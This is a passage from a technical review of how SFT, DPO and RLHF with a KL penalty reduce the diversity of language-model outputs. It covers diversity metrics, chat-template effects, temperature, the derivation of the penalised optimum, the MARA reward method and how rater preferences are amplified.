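For problems with checkable answers, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice p is unknown. Estimating it from a few samples and putting it into the formula gives a result that is too low on average, so researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and compute the share of possible groups of k that contain a correct one:

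pass@k ≈ 1 − (number of ways to choose k from n − c) / (number of ways to choose k from n)

With 3 correct answers among 20 samples, this gives 0.60 for k = 5, while the simple formula with p = 0.15 gives 0.56.

For a single problem, pass@k gives no information beyond p. It reflects variety only when averaged over many problems, as in the earlier example of a model that always solves the same fifth of them. It does not measure variety among correct answers, since one proof repeated a hundred times counts the same as a hundred different proofs. Guessing can also score well, since a model that picks at random among four options has a pass@10 of 94%.

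Open-ended tasks have the opposite problem, since a measure of variety alone gives credit for bad outputs. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count only outputs that pass a quality threshold:

effective diversity = (number of different valid outputs) / (number of outputs sampled)

They apply this to programs written from an open-ended description. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error, and two programs count as the same if they return the same values on all the inputs.

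Adding a quality threshold to a diversity measure can reverse which model ranks as more diverse. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run and all 20 behave differently, while a fine-tuned model writes 100, of which 90 run and show 45 different behaviours. The base model's valid programs are more varied, but its effective diversity, the number of distinct valid behaviours divided by the number of programs written, is 0.20 against the fine-tuned model's 0.45. Shypula and colleagues report a reversal of this kind for preference-tuned models. Effective diversity is the better measure for someone who wants many usable programs from a fixed number of samples, but testing whether training narrowed the distribution requires measuring diversity among the valid outputs alone.

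When only valid outputs are compared, the share that are distinct falls as their number grows, even if the distribution stays the same. If a model draws evenly from 20 ideas, 5 valid samples will contain about 4.5 different ideas (90%), while 50 will contain about 18.5 (37%). Shypula and his colleagues therefore average over pairs instead, but their rule for programs, as published, gives the maximum distance to a pair in which one program works and the other crashes. Ten working copies of one program score 0, but replacing five of them with programs that crash raises the score to 0.56. Their version for stories avoids this by multiplying the two quality scores.

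### The branching factor of base and fine-tuned models

Yang and colleagues used the branching factor to compare base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with their "aligned" versions, which had gone through instruction tuning, RLHF or both. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories, writing with a list of banned words, and prompts made of random characters. They drew 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1, using top-p sampling to limit each draw to the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

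The aligned models had branching factors two to five times lower overall. The gap was widest at the start of the response, where alignment cut the branching factor tenfold, from about 12 to 1.2. Alignment made more difference than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

The branching factor also tended to fall as a response went on, in base and aligned models alike. To find out why, Yang and his colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again. It therefore seems to fall as a model conditions on more of its own text, even without fine-tuning.

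They also used the story task to measure public models after successive stages of training. SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Starting from the SFT model, DPO and PPO each reduced it to 2.17. In this pipeline, most of the narrowing came before any preference training, and PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, narrowed the model no more than DPO did. SFT didn't have the larger effect in every model, though. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%, while in the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

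A variant called iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects preferences on the model's latest outputs, preserved more variety than ordinary DPO. Yang and his colleagues suggest that training on fresh samples helps, and contrast iterative DPO with DPO and PPO, which they call offline. But PPO also trains on fresh samples from the current model, so fresh samples can't be the whole explanation.

In another experiment, a Llama 3 70B base model wrote the responses, and a small aligned model supplied one word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the response, and the branching factor dropped quickly after them. Yang and his colleagues infer that alignment steers a model toward continuations that already have a low branching factor in the base model. This is sharpening only in a loose sense, because the base model rarely chose the opening words that led to those continuations.

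The main weakness of the study is that the aligned models received their prompts in an official chat template and the base models did not. A chat template is the fixed format, with markers for the user's and assistant's turns, that developers use for conversations during fine-tuning. The twofold to fivefold gap and the drop from base to SFT may therefore be partly due to the change in format rather than the change in weights. The comparison of DPO with PPO doesn't have this problem.

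### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of two fine-tuning methods uses the same starting model, prompts, chat template, temperature, number of samples and response length. It also compares the resulting models at equal quality or equal distance from the reference model. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

The starting model matters because fine-tuning can only remove variety that is still there. DPO may appear harmless only because the SFT model it was applied to already had little variety.

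The template can have a large effect on diversity even when the weights don't change. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same instructions with and without the full template, at temperature 1. The nine tasks included answering questions, finishing stories and making up news items. Responses were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one story task, the average embedding distance between Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. When asked for random news, a model using the template wrote overwhelmingly about science.

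They also tried two intermediate formats, one with meaningless markers in place of the real ones and one with only the words "user" and "assistant". Responses in both formats were less varied than responses to the bare instruction. One of the five models, Tülu 3 8B SFT, had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and its embedding distance on the same story task still rose from 0.39 to 0.56 when they removed the template. A model can evidently learn to associate a narrow style with a format without any RLHF.

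Yun and colleagues did not exclude poor responses from these comparisons, so some of the extra variety without a template may come from rambling or misread instructions. The formula they give for scoring the news, travel and book tasks can't exceed 1, but they report values up to 4.8, so the table probably contains ordinary entropies instead. Even so, a researcher who tests a base model without a template and a tuned model with one can't attribute the whole difference to training.

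### Why raising the temperature is not a remedy

When Janus raised the temperature, text-davinci-002 became incoherent rather than varied. The four-output example from the discussion of KL divergence shows why temperature can't restore a lost mode. The concentrated model gives 1% to each of the last three outputs, although only the fourth is a mode of the target. At a temperature of 2, each of the three rises to about 8%. Outputs with equal probability remain equally likely at any temperature, so raising it makes the lost mode no more likely than the two bad outputs.

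In real text, bad continuations vastly outnumber good ones. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) estimated that 0.03% of the vocabulary is enough to cover 90% of the next-token probability in programming problems, and about 4% in stories. Longer responses are more likely to contain at least one unacceptable token. If the chance of one at each step rises from 0.1% to 1%, the share of 200-token responses without any falls from 82% to 13%.

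They separate two quantities that a single diversity score mixes together. Precision is the share of the model's outputs that are plausible under a target distribution, and recall is the share of the target that the model covers. In the version they use for theory, recall is

recall = Σ min(P(y), Q(y) / λ)

where P is the target and Q the model. With λ = 0.1, an output counts in full if the model gives it at least a tenth of its probability under the target. Verine and his colleagues prove, for a simplified model of text, that recall eventually falls as temperature rises. In experiments with fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on programming contests, where they used pass@100 minus pass@1 as a stand-in for recall, raising the temperature to as much as 2 improved it little or not at all before it declined. The same happened with small models fine-tuned to write stories.

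Changing the training loss worked better. A one-billion-parameter OLMo model fine-tuned on stories with the ordinary next-token loss had a recall of 8.9% and a precision of 81.4%. Using a loss that Verine and colleagues designed to favour recall raised recall to 12.6% at almost the same precision. Verine and colleagues did not test whether temperature could bring a fine-tuned model back to the variety of its own base model, so their evidence on that question is indirect. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) came closer to testing this in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*. They found that stories from ten models resembled one another more than human stories did and that changing the temperature made no meaningful difference.

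On mathematics problems, much of the harm from a high temperature occurs at a few sensitive positions, such as the result of an intermediate sum. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, trained a small classifier to detect these positions, then took the top token there and sampled freely elsewhere. This gave more variety among correct answers at the same accuracy. They compared methods by running each at many temperatures and plotting variety against accuracy. This is fairer than comparing them at a single temperature, because a temperature of 1 may suit a base model and be too high for a tuned one, or the reverse.

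### Samples, length and distance

The number of samples limits how high some measures can go. A Vendi score from 16 responses can't exceed 16, and a count of different ideas keeps growing as more responses are drawn. Scores from different studies are therefore rarely comparable, even when they have the same name.

Because the branching factor tends to fall over the course of a response, a model that writes longer answers will have a lower average than one that writes shorter answers, even if the two are equally uncertain at every position. Yang and colleagues therefore cut responses to equal lengths when they compared reasoning models, which write long answers, with ordinary chat models. The reasoning models still had lower branching factors, including at the start.

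Matching distance from the reference model is the hardest condition to meet and probably the most important for judging objectives. With almost any method, a developer can keep the model close to its reference by using a large β or stopping early. If a PPO run ends at a KL divergence of 20 nats from its reference model and a DPO run ends at 5, a difference in variety may reflect only how far each model moved. It is better to train several models with each method and compare those with equal KL divergence, or to plot variety against KL divergence. Comparing models at equal reward or accuracy serves a similar purpose, but it can give a different result when one method gains more quality per unit of KL divergence.

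### Story structure and the choice of baseline

Fiction is a hard test for these measures because stories can differ in wording and subject and still develop in the same way. The 2026 workshop paper *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines the emotional arcs of stories and their types of opening. It reports that variety in both collapses even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. Researchers had judged those methods by differences in wording and by embedding distance, so a method can score well on the usual measures without preserving the variety that readers care about.

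Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, tracked how story structure changed across training stages. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, another 230 that recruited writers wrote in workshops, and 100 from a self-publishing site. They cut each story at four points and had four versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo write continuations, five for each cut. The versions were the base model and the models after SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

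One of their measures looks at how evenly a story moves. They compute the embedding distance between each sentence and the next, then divide the standard deviation of these distances by their average. The result is high if a story lingers on a subject and then jumps, and low if it advances in equal steps. They also measured how much writing style varied from story to story, and how much it varied among the five continuations of the same opening. For *The New Yorker*, the results were:

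| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO and RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of movement | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 |
| Style variance across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Style variance for one opening (base = 1) | – | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37–0.43 |

SFT removed 86% of the base model's variance across stories but only 17% of its variance for a given opening. Most of the loss for a given opening came with DPO, and RLVR then changed little on any of the three measures. Which stage appears to reduce diversity most therefore depends on whether diversity is measured across inputs or for a single input. The base model again received plain text while the others received a chat template and an instruction, so the SFT column includes the effect of format.

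The choice of baseline matters just as much. The SFT model had lost most of the base model's stylistic variety across stories, but it was only slightly more uniform than human writers. The base model was six times as varied as human writers. Li and his colleagues describe its style as sprawling, so fine-tuning removed some variety that human fiction doesn't have.

The emotional content of the stories changed in a similar way. About 20% of sentences in the human continuations expressed conflict, compared with 47% for the base model and 7.5% for the final one. Li and colleagues write that the final model ended further from the human level than the base model had been, on conflict and on two other measures of emotion. But by their own rounded figures for conflict, the final model was closer in percentage points, having gone from 27 points above the human level to 12.5 points below it. The final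 model wrote in much the same register whichever collection the opening came from, so it looked far from *The New Yorker* and fairly close to the self-published stories.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model measures the combined effect of all its fine-tuning. The SFT model is the right baseline for the effect of preference training, because RLHF and DPO usually start there. Comparison with human responses can show whether a model's outputs are too narrow for their purpose, but a set of human stories usually has many authors, and a single author writing five continuations would probably repeat herself too. Models are also not always narrower than people. Skobelev and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models before any further training. Three of the four had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 when compared with answers to public opinion surveys. The ratios ranged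 from 0.74 to 1.64 when compared with human solutions to programming problems, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than people did.

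## The distribution that RLHF with a KL penalty aims at

For any prompt, researchers can write down the exact distribution that would maximise the RLHF objective. They can then work out how much narrowing the objective itself would produce, separately from what the data and the optimisation process add.

### Reward alone

Suppose a developer trains a model only to earn a high average reward:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] = Σ π(y) · r(y)

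Here π is the model's output distribution for one prompt and r(y) is the reward for response y. The expected reward can't exceed the reward of the highest-scoring response, so the model maximizes it by putting all its probability on that response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". If several responses tie for the top score, always giving the same one scores as well as dividing the probability among them in any other way.

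Neither better exploration nor a better reward would help. The optimum would be the same if training sampled every possible response equally often, and even if r captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal model would still give only one answer. Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation and summarization, where a single best answer might seem to be enough. It shows how uncertain the model is, and methods that use the whole distribution often produce better text than the single most probable output.

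### Adding the penalty

RLHF normally subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Finding the optimum takes a few lines of algebra. The KL divergence is itself an average over the model's responses, so both terms fit inside one average:

J(π) = E_π[r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y)]

Taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β · E_π[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

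The product π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is positive for every response the reference model can produce, but it doesn't add up to one. Dividing by its sum, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β log Z

Z depends only on the reference model, the reward and β, so training can't change it. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the model π to π*. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal distribution.

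Two reverse KLs appear in this derivation. The penalty measures the policy's distance from the reference model, and the other measures its distance from the target distribution. The claim that RLHF minimises a mode-seeking divergence is about the second.

To see what shape π* can take, suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the reward model scores them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.

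| Distribution | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.58 | below 0.001 | 0.69 |
| Target, β = 0.01 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | below 0.01 |

At β = 0.1, the bad answer is gone from the target, and the probabilities of the two good answers are closer to equal than in the reference. At β = 0.01, A is gone too because its reward is slightly lower, even though the reference model gave it most of the time. The reward, the reference and the direction of the KL are the same in every row.

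### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the likelihood of new evidence. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then π* is exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. RLHF then amounts to variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to a posterior that is too complicated to compute.

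They conclude that the penalty explains why RLHF can preserve the original model's fluency and variety. They compare RLHF with two variations. Reinforcement learning without the penalty produces degenerate text, while generative distributional control, which minimises a forward KL to an explicit target and isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense, works about as well as RLHF. They infer that RLHF must succeed by matching a distribution rather than by maximising reward.

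This is a good argument for having a penalty, but the penalty doesn't guarantee variety. Since exp(r/β) equals exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, setting β to 0.001 has the same effect as counting the same piece of evidence a thousand times. A thousand independent observations would justify a peaked posterior, but in RLHF the posterior may be based on only one judgement from one reward model.

The Bayesian reading also lets us distinguish between training toward a bad target and failing to reach a good one. People who call RLHF mode-seeking are usually thinking of a failure to reach the target, but GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target itself is often the problem.

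### How peaked the target is

GX-Chen and colleagues compare pairs of responses. Z cancels when one divides π*(y₁) by π*(y₂), which leaves

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

We can therefore calculate how much more likely one response is than another at the optimum from their reference probabilities, their rewards and β, without listing all the other responses.

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum at β = 0.1 makes the higher-reward one e times as likely as the other, or about 2.7 times. At β = 0.01 it is about 22,000 times as likely. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the ratio is e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. Reward model scores are noisy, and few people would trust a difference of 0.1 between two good answers, but the optimum at that β would almost never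 produce the lower-scoring one. Replacing the KL penalty with a plain entropy bonus of strength η makes the target proportional to exp(r(y)/η), which GX-Chen and colleagues note has the same exponential sensitivity.

When two responses have equal rewards, the last term disappears and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. Equal rewards are usual when a program marks answers only as right or wrong. If the reference model gives one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, so does the optimal model.

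GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a form of collapse because they use a demanding standard, under which a target is multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability. But the equal-reward optimum keeps correct answers as varied as they were in the reference model, with the rarer solution neither promoted nor suppressed relative to the others. With a small β, the optimum is the reference distribution with the wrong answers almost entirely removed, while a large β leaves many of them in. A run that makes correct answers less varied than they were in the reference has therefore moved away from the objective's optimum.

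When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β decides which response wins. In one of their simulations, with 100 possible outputs, one mode has a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05, and the other has a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of about −5.95. The two are equally likely when the difference in reward, divided by β, exactly offsets the difference in log probability:

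β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13

The familiar mode is more likely under the target distribution when β is above this value, and the better-scoring mode is more likely when β is below it. The simulation was consistent with this, as the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. By the same formula, the better-scoring mode is more than ten times as likely as the familiar one once β falls below about 0.06, and about ten billion times as likely at β = 0.01.

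A developer could in principle tune β to keep both modes, but the value that balances them depends on the pair. A real prompt has many good answers with different rewards and reference probabilities, so no single β can balance them all. Raising β to keep the rarer answers also keeps more of the bad ones.

### A forward KL penalty has a different optimum

If reverse KL is mode-seeking and forward KL is mass-covering, an obvious repair is to turn the penalty around and subtract β · KL(π_ref‖π). The optimum of this objective, as GX-Chen and colleagues derive it, is

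π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number slightly or greatly above the highest reward, whichever makes the probabilities add up to one. (The formula assumes that the reference model can produce at least one of the best responses.) The exponential has gone, but the denominator becomes very small for the best response when β is small, and that response then takes nearly everything.

In the three-answer example, this target at β = 0.01 gives B about 94%, A about 6% and C about 0.2%. At β = 0.001, B has more than 99%. As β decreases, the probabilities of the other answers shrink roughly in proportion to it. This is slower than under a reverse KL penalty, but a small enough β still makes the target as peaked as one likes. If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is again the same as in the reference model.

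The intuition fails because "mass-covering" describes the result of minimising a forward KL to a target, whereas the objective here combines a forward KL penalty with the average reward. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, training on this objective doesn't follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target.

Some developers may be using a forward KL penalty without meaning to. Software can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates the KL from samples, and how it does so affects training. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examine two estimates that are both correct on average. The simpler one, K1, is log(π/π_ref) for each sampled token. The other, K3, is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π, and it varies less from sample to sample. A programmer can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, which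 the software differentiates to compute each update.

Of the four combinations, only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average for the reverse KL between whole responses. K1 in the loss gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty appears in the program's output but does not systematically pull the model towards the reference model. GRPO uses K3 in the loss. Its gradient weights each token by π_ref/π, and averaging that over tokens drawn from π gives the gradient of a forward KL on the next token. This supports the suspicion, mentioned by GX-Chen and colleagues, that GRPO estimates a forward KL where a reverse one was intended.

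Shah and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss. K1 in the loss made it unstable at several values of β, and K3 in the reward made it fail. They measured accuracy and stability, so the experiment doesn't show which version keeps more variety. The results do mean that π* describes the aim of a particular run only if the code implements the penalty as written.

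### Changing the reward to balance the target

GX-Chen and colleagues use the ratio formula to design a different target. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold τ for a good response. In each batch of samples, it picks as an anchor, z, the good response with the highest reference probability. Responses below the threshold keep their reward, and each good response y gets a new one:

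r̄(y) = r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The bonus exactly cancels the advantage the reference model gives to familiar responses, so every response above the threshold has the same probability in the new target. In the three-answer example with τ = 0.5 and β = 0.01, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.5, while B's reward drops from 0.6 to about 0.507. A and B then each have half the probability. The method avoids the exponential by discarding the information that B was slightly better.

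One test of MARA used a task with two right answers. Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, in a set format, and got a reward of 1 for doing so. With the ordinary reward, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one run. In most cases that number was 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, the model learned in many runs to give both numbers about equally often while still getting the format right.

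The target distribution doesn't easily explain why the ordinary runs collapsed. Both numbers earn the same reward, so at the optimum the ratio of their probabilities should match the base model's for every β. Unless the base model almost never answered 2, the runs went past the optimum. If some runs settled on 2 while most settled on 1, they can't all have been approaching the same optimum. The result is therefore better evidence about how optimisation proceeded than about the objective, although MARA evidently counteracts the problem.

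In the chat experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, with RLOO, and with RLOO plus MARA. RLOO is a simpler algorithm than GRPO that compares each sampled response with the others for the same prompt. They took the threshold from the upper range of the rewards in each batch, and used a different reward model to score the answers to the test prompts.

| Model | Test reward | Word variety (EAD) | Embedding distance | Distinct answers |
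|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA with a forward KL penalty did best on reward, word variety and the number of functionally distinct answers among ten. But the standard error on the last figure is about 0.25, so the gain over RLOO is roughly twice the uncertainty of the difference, and the reverse KL version's difference from RLOO is within the noise. Embedding distance, the table's closest measure of variety in meaning, stayed below its starting level in every trained model, and was no higher with MARA than with GRPO. These figures don't fully support the claim on GX-Chen and colleagues' project page that the method improves diversity "exactly as the theory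 predicts".

They also applied it to models that propose drug molecules, where the goal is to find many different candidates. Each run could evaluate 10,000 molecules. On one task, the existing method, REINVENT, found an average of 6,569 unique molecules scoring above 0.80 over five runs, and MARA found 6,834. MARA's molecules fell into 59 broadly different structural groups, compared with 67 for REINVENT, so the additional molecules didn't extend the range. In some comparisons, adjusting REINVENT's own reward scale did as well as MARA. On the harder task, the best REINVENT setting found 1,488 molecules above 0.85 and the best MARA setting found 1,404, though results varied widely between runs.

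One possible reason for the modest gains is that MARA balances probability across strings rather than across meanings. If one idea has a thousand acceptable phrasings and another has ten, a target that is uniform over strings gives the first idea a hundred times the probability of the second.

### Holding the target fixed and changing the divergence

None of this tests whether reverse KL itself causes narrowing. That requires keeping the target the same and changing only the divergence that training minimises. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) did this in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, using GPT-2, mostly the smallest version (117 million parameters). Their results are old and come from models far smaller and less capable than current chatbots.

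"Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization" presents a training method that can minimise any of a family of divergences to a chosen target distribution. The paper uses forward KL, reverse KL, total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) and Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two KLs. When the target is π*, the reverse KL version is the same as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

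In the main comparison, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a text has positive sentiment, and β was 0.1. The target is therefore proportional to the reference distribution times the tenth power of the classifier's probability, so a 99% positive rating multiplies a text's weight by about eight times as much as an 80% rating does. With β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 would change the relative weight of two texts far more.

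Training with reverse KL produced high-quality text that was the most positive but the least varied. It brought the model closest to the target as measured by reverse KL but did not reduce the other three divergences. Go and colleagues interpret this as the model capturing only part of the target. Training with any of the other three reduced all four divergences. The order of the methods stayed the same when Go and colleagues increased the model's size to 1.5 billion parameters.

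They attribute the difference to the weight that each divergence gives a sampled text. Under reverse KL, a text that is very improbable under the target gets an extreme negative weight, so the model shifts to regions where the target probability is high. Under forward KL, a text that is much more probable under the target than under the model gets a very large positive weight, which encourages coverage but makes training noisy.

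The effect was weaker on a second kind of task, which rewarded texts for containing a particular word, such as "amazing" or "Wikileaks". Reverse KL again tended to give lower entropy, but the generated sentences weren't significantly less diverse. Training with forward KL ended further from the target on this task than the other methods did, even when the distance was measured by forward KL. Go and colleagues suspect that noise in its updates caused this.

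They also ran a version in which the target was another pretrained model with the same architecture, so the model being trained could match it exactly. Under reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply early in training, then recovered as the model covered the rest of the target. Theory predicts this for a flexible model, but a developer who stopped training during the drop would have a narrower model than the objective's optimum.

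So the direction of the KL can narrow a model's output distribution even when the target is mild, at least in small models that can't fully match the target. Finding out whether the effect is as large in today's models would require repeating the experiment with a modern reference model and reward.

### Does the penalty protect variety?

Some researchers argue that the KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues formally that the penalised model cannot collapse to a deterministic distribution. The penalty includes a reward for entropy, and if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does π*, because exp(r/β) is never zero.

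Both statements are true, but a response can have a nonzero probability and still be too unlikely ever to be sampled. In the example with β = 0.001, the response that scores 0.1 lower has less than one part in 10⁴³ of the better one's probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view of the penalty. It argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse and the KL term only opposes it, so developers have to tune the term carefully. It proposes dividing each reward by the model's current probability of that outcome, which makes rare good outcomes count for more. The penalty then no longer has to prevent collapse and only has to keep the model close to its reference.

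The Conjecture researchers who followed up on text-davinci-002 made a quantitative version of the defence, arguing that a small enough KL forces the two models' entropies to be close. The standard inequalities behind such a bound show that the KL has to be very small. A KL of d nats limits the total variation between the distributions to √(d/2), and the entropies can then differ by at most about that limit times the logarithm of the number of possible responses. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that logarithm is about 1,080 nats, so even a KL of 0.02 nats, which limits the total variation to 0.1, allows a loss of about 108 nats. If the reference model's text has roughly 1 nat of entropy per token, the bound allows all of it to be lost. Above 2 nats of KL, the bound places no limit on the loss.

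The penalty does even less to preserve variety of meaning. A model can drop every kind of response but one with a KL of only −ln s, where s is the fraction of the reference model's responses that are of that kind. Suppose the reference model ends one story in a thousand with a wedding. A model that ends every story with a wedding, but otherwise writes such stories just as the reference model does, has a KL of only 6.9 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.69, which might be enough to prevent this. At β = 0.001 it is 0.007, and a slightly higher reward for weddings would outweigh it.

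### How close real runs come to the optimum

Ratios such as 10⁴³ describe a model that has finished optimising, and real runs stop long before that. If the best response to a prompt is 200 tokens long and the reference model gives each token a log probability of −1 on average, a model that always produces that response has a KL of 200 nats from the reference. A run that ends at 10 or 20 nats is still far from such an optimum.

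The published value of β is also a poor guide by itself. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the target as dividing β by ten, so β = 0.01 can be a strong penalty with one reward model and a negligible one with another. In the chat experiment of GX-Chen and colleagues, average training reward rose from about 11 to about 15, which suggests that gaps between responses can be much larger than 0.1. Developers also often change β during training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that they may adjust it to hold the KL near a chosen value, in which case β depends on the KL they chose.

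A rough calculation shows how much the KL matters. Suppose that the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The target for a given β then has an average reward higher by s²/β and a KL from the reference of s²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

gain in average reward = s · √(2 · KL)

Korbak and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers found average reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL during RLHF, and list this as something the Bayesian view had yet to explain. The bell curve assumption would explain it if, during training, the model's distribution stays close to the targets for smaller and smaller β.

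On that assumption, a run that stops at 10 nats resembles the target for β = s/√20, or about 0.22s, even if its nominal β was a hundred times smaller. If one response scores 0.1s above another, training then multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 1.6, which is too small a change to call collapse. If it scores two standard deviations above, the ratio is multiplied by about 7,700. Moderate RLHF would therefore remove clearly inferior responses but mostly preserve the relative probabilities of good responses with similar scores. However, if the reward model consistently scores one style or subject two standard deviations higher, 10 nats is enough to make it nearly universal.

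Stopping training early leaves the model with more variety if the target is peaked and the model approaches it steadily. But if the target is broad, the model may first pass through a narrow phase, as GPT-2 did under reverse KL, and stopping early can leave it narrow.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure how far a trained model is from π*, which is difficult because nobody can compute Z directly. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to estimate Z. The method builds many partial responses in parallel, repeatedly copying the promising ones and discarding the rest, and uses the resulting weights to bound log Z from below. With one exact sample from the target, it can also bound log Z from above. Such a sample is available when the target is the posterior for a simulated observation.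 For example, if one draws a review from the reference model and then draws a star rating from a classifier's probabilities for that review, the review is an exact sample from the distribution of reviews given that rating.

An estimate of Z lets us estimate the KL divergence between the model and the target in both directions. Zhao and colleagues recommend the forward direction for detecting modes that PPO has dropped. A model that has lost half of a broad target can still have a small reverse KL, but its forward KL will be very large. If both are small and the model is still repetitive, the model matches its target closely and the target is narrow.

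## What human preferences add to the narrowing

In RLHF, the shape of the target distribution depends on scores from a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between responses. How people choose and how the reward model turns their choices into scores can therefore narrow the target before optimisation has any effect. Much of this narrowing also occurs in other methods that fit the same preferences.

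### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

If a share p of raters prefer y, the best-fitting rewards differ by log[p/(1 − p)]. For p = 80% the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. Substituting it into the ratio formula for the RLHF optimum gives

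π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive an equivalent formula and apply it to an 80/20 preference split with β = 0.1. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimal model gives the preferred answer with odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, which is 99.9999% of the time. They say β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

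| Raters who prefer y | y at β = 1 | y at β = 0.1 | y at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | above 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | above 99.9999% |

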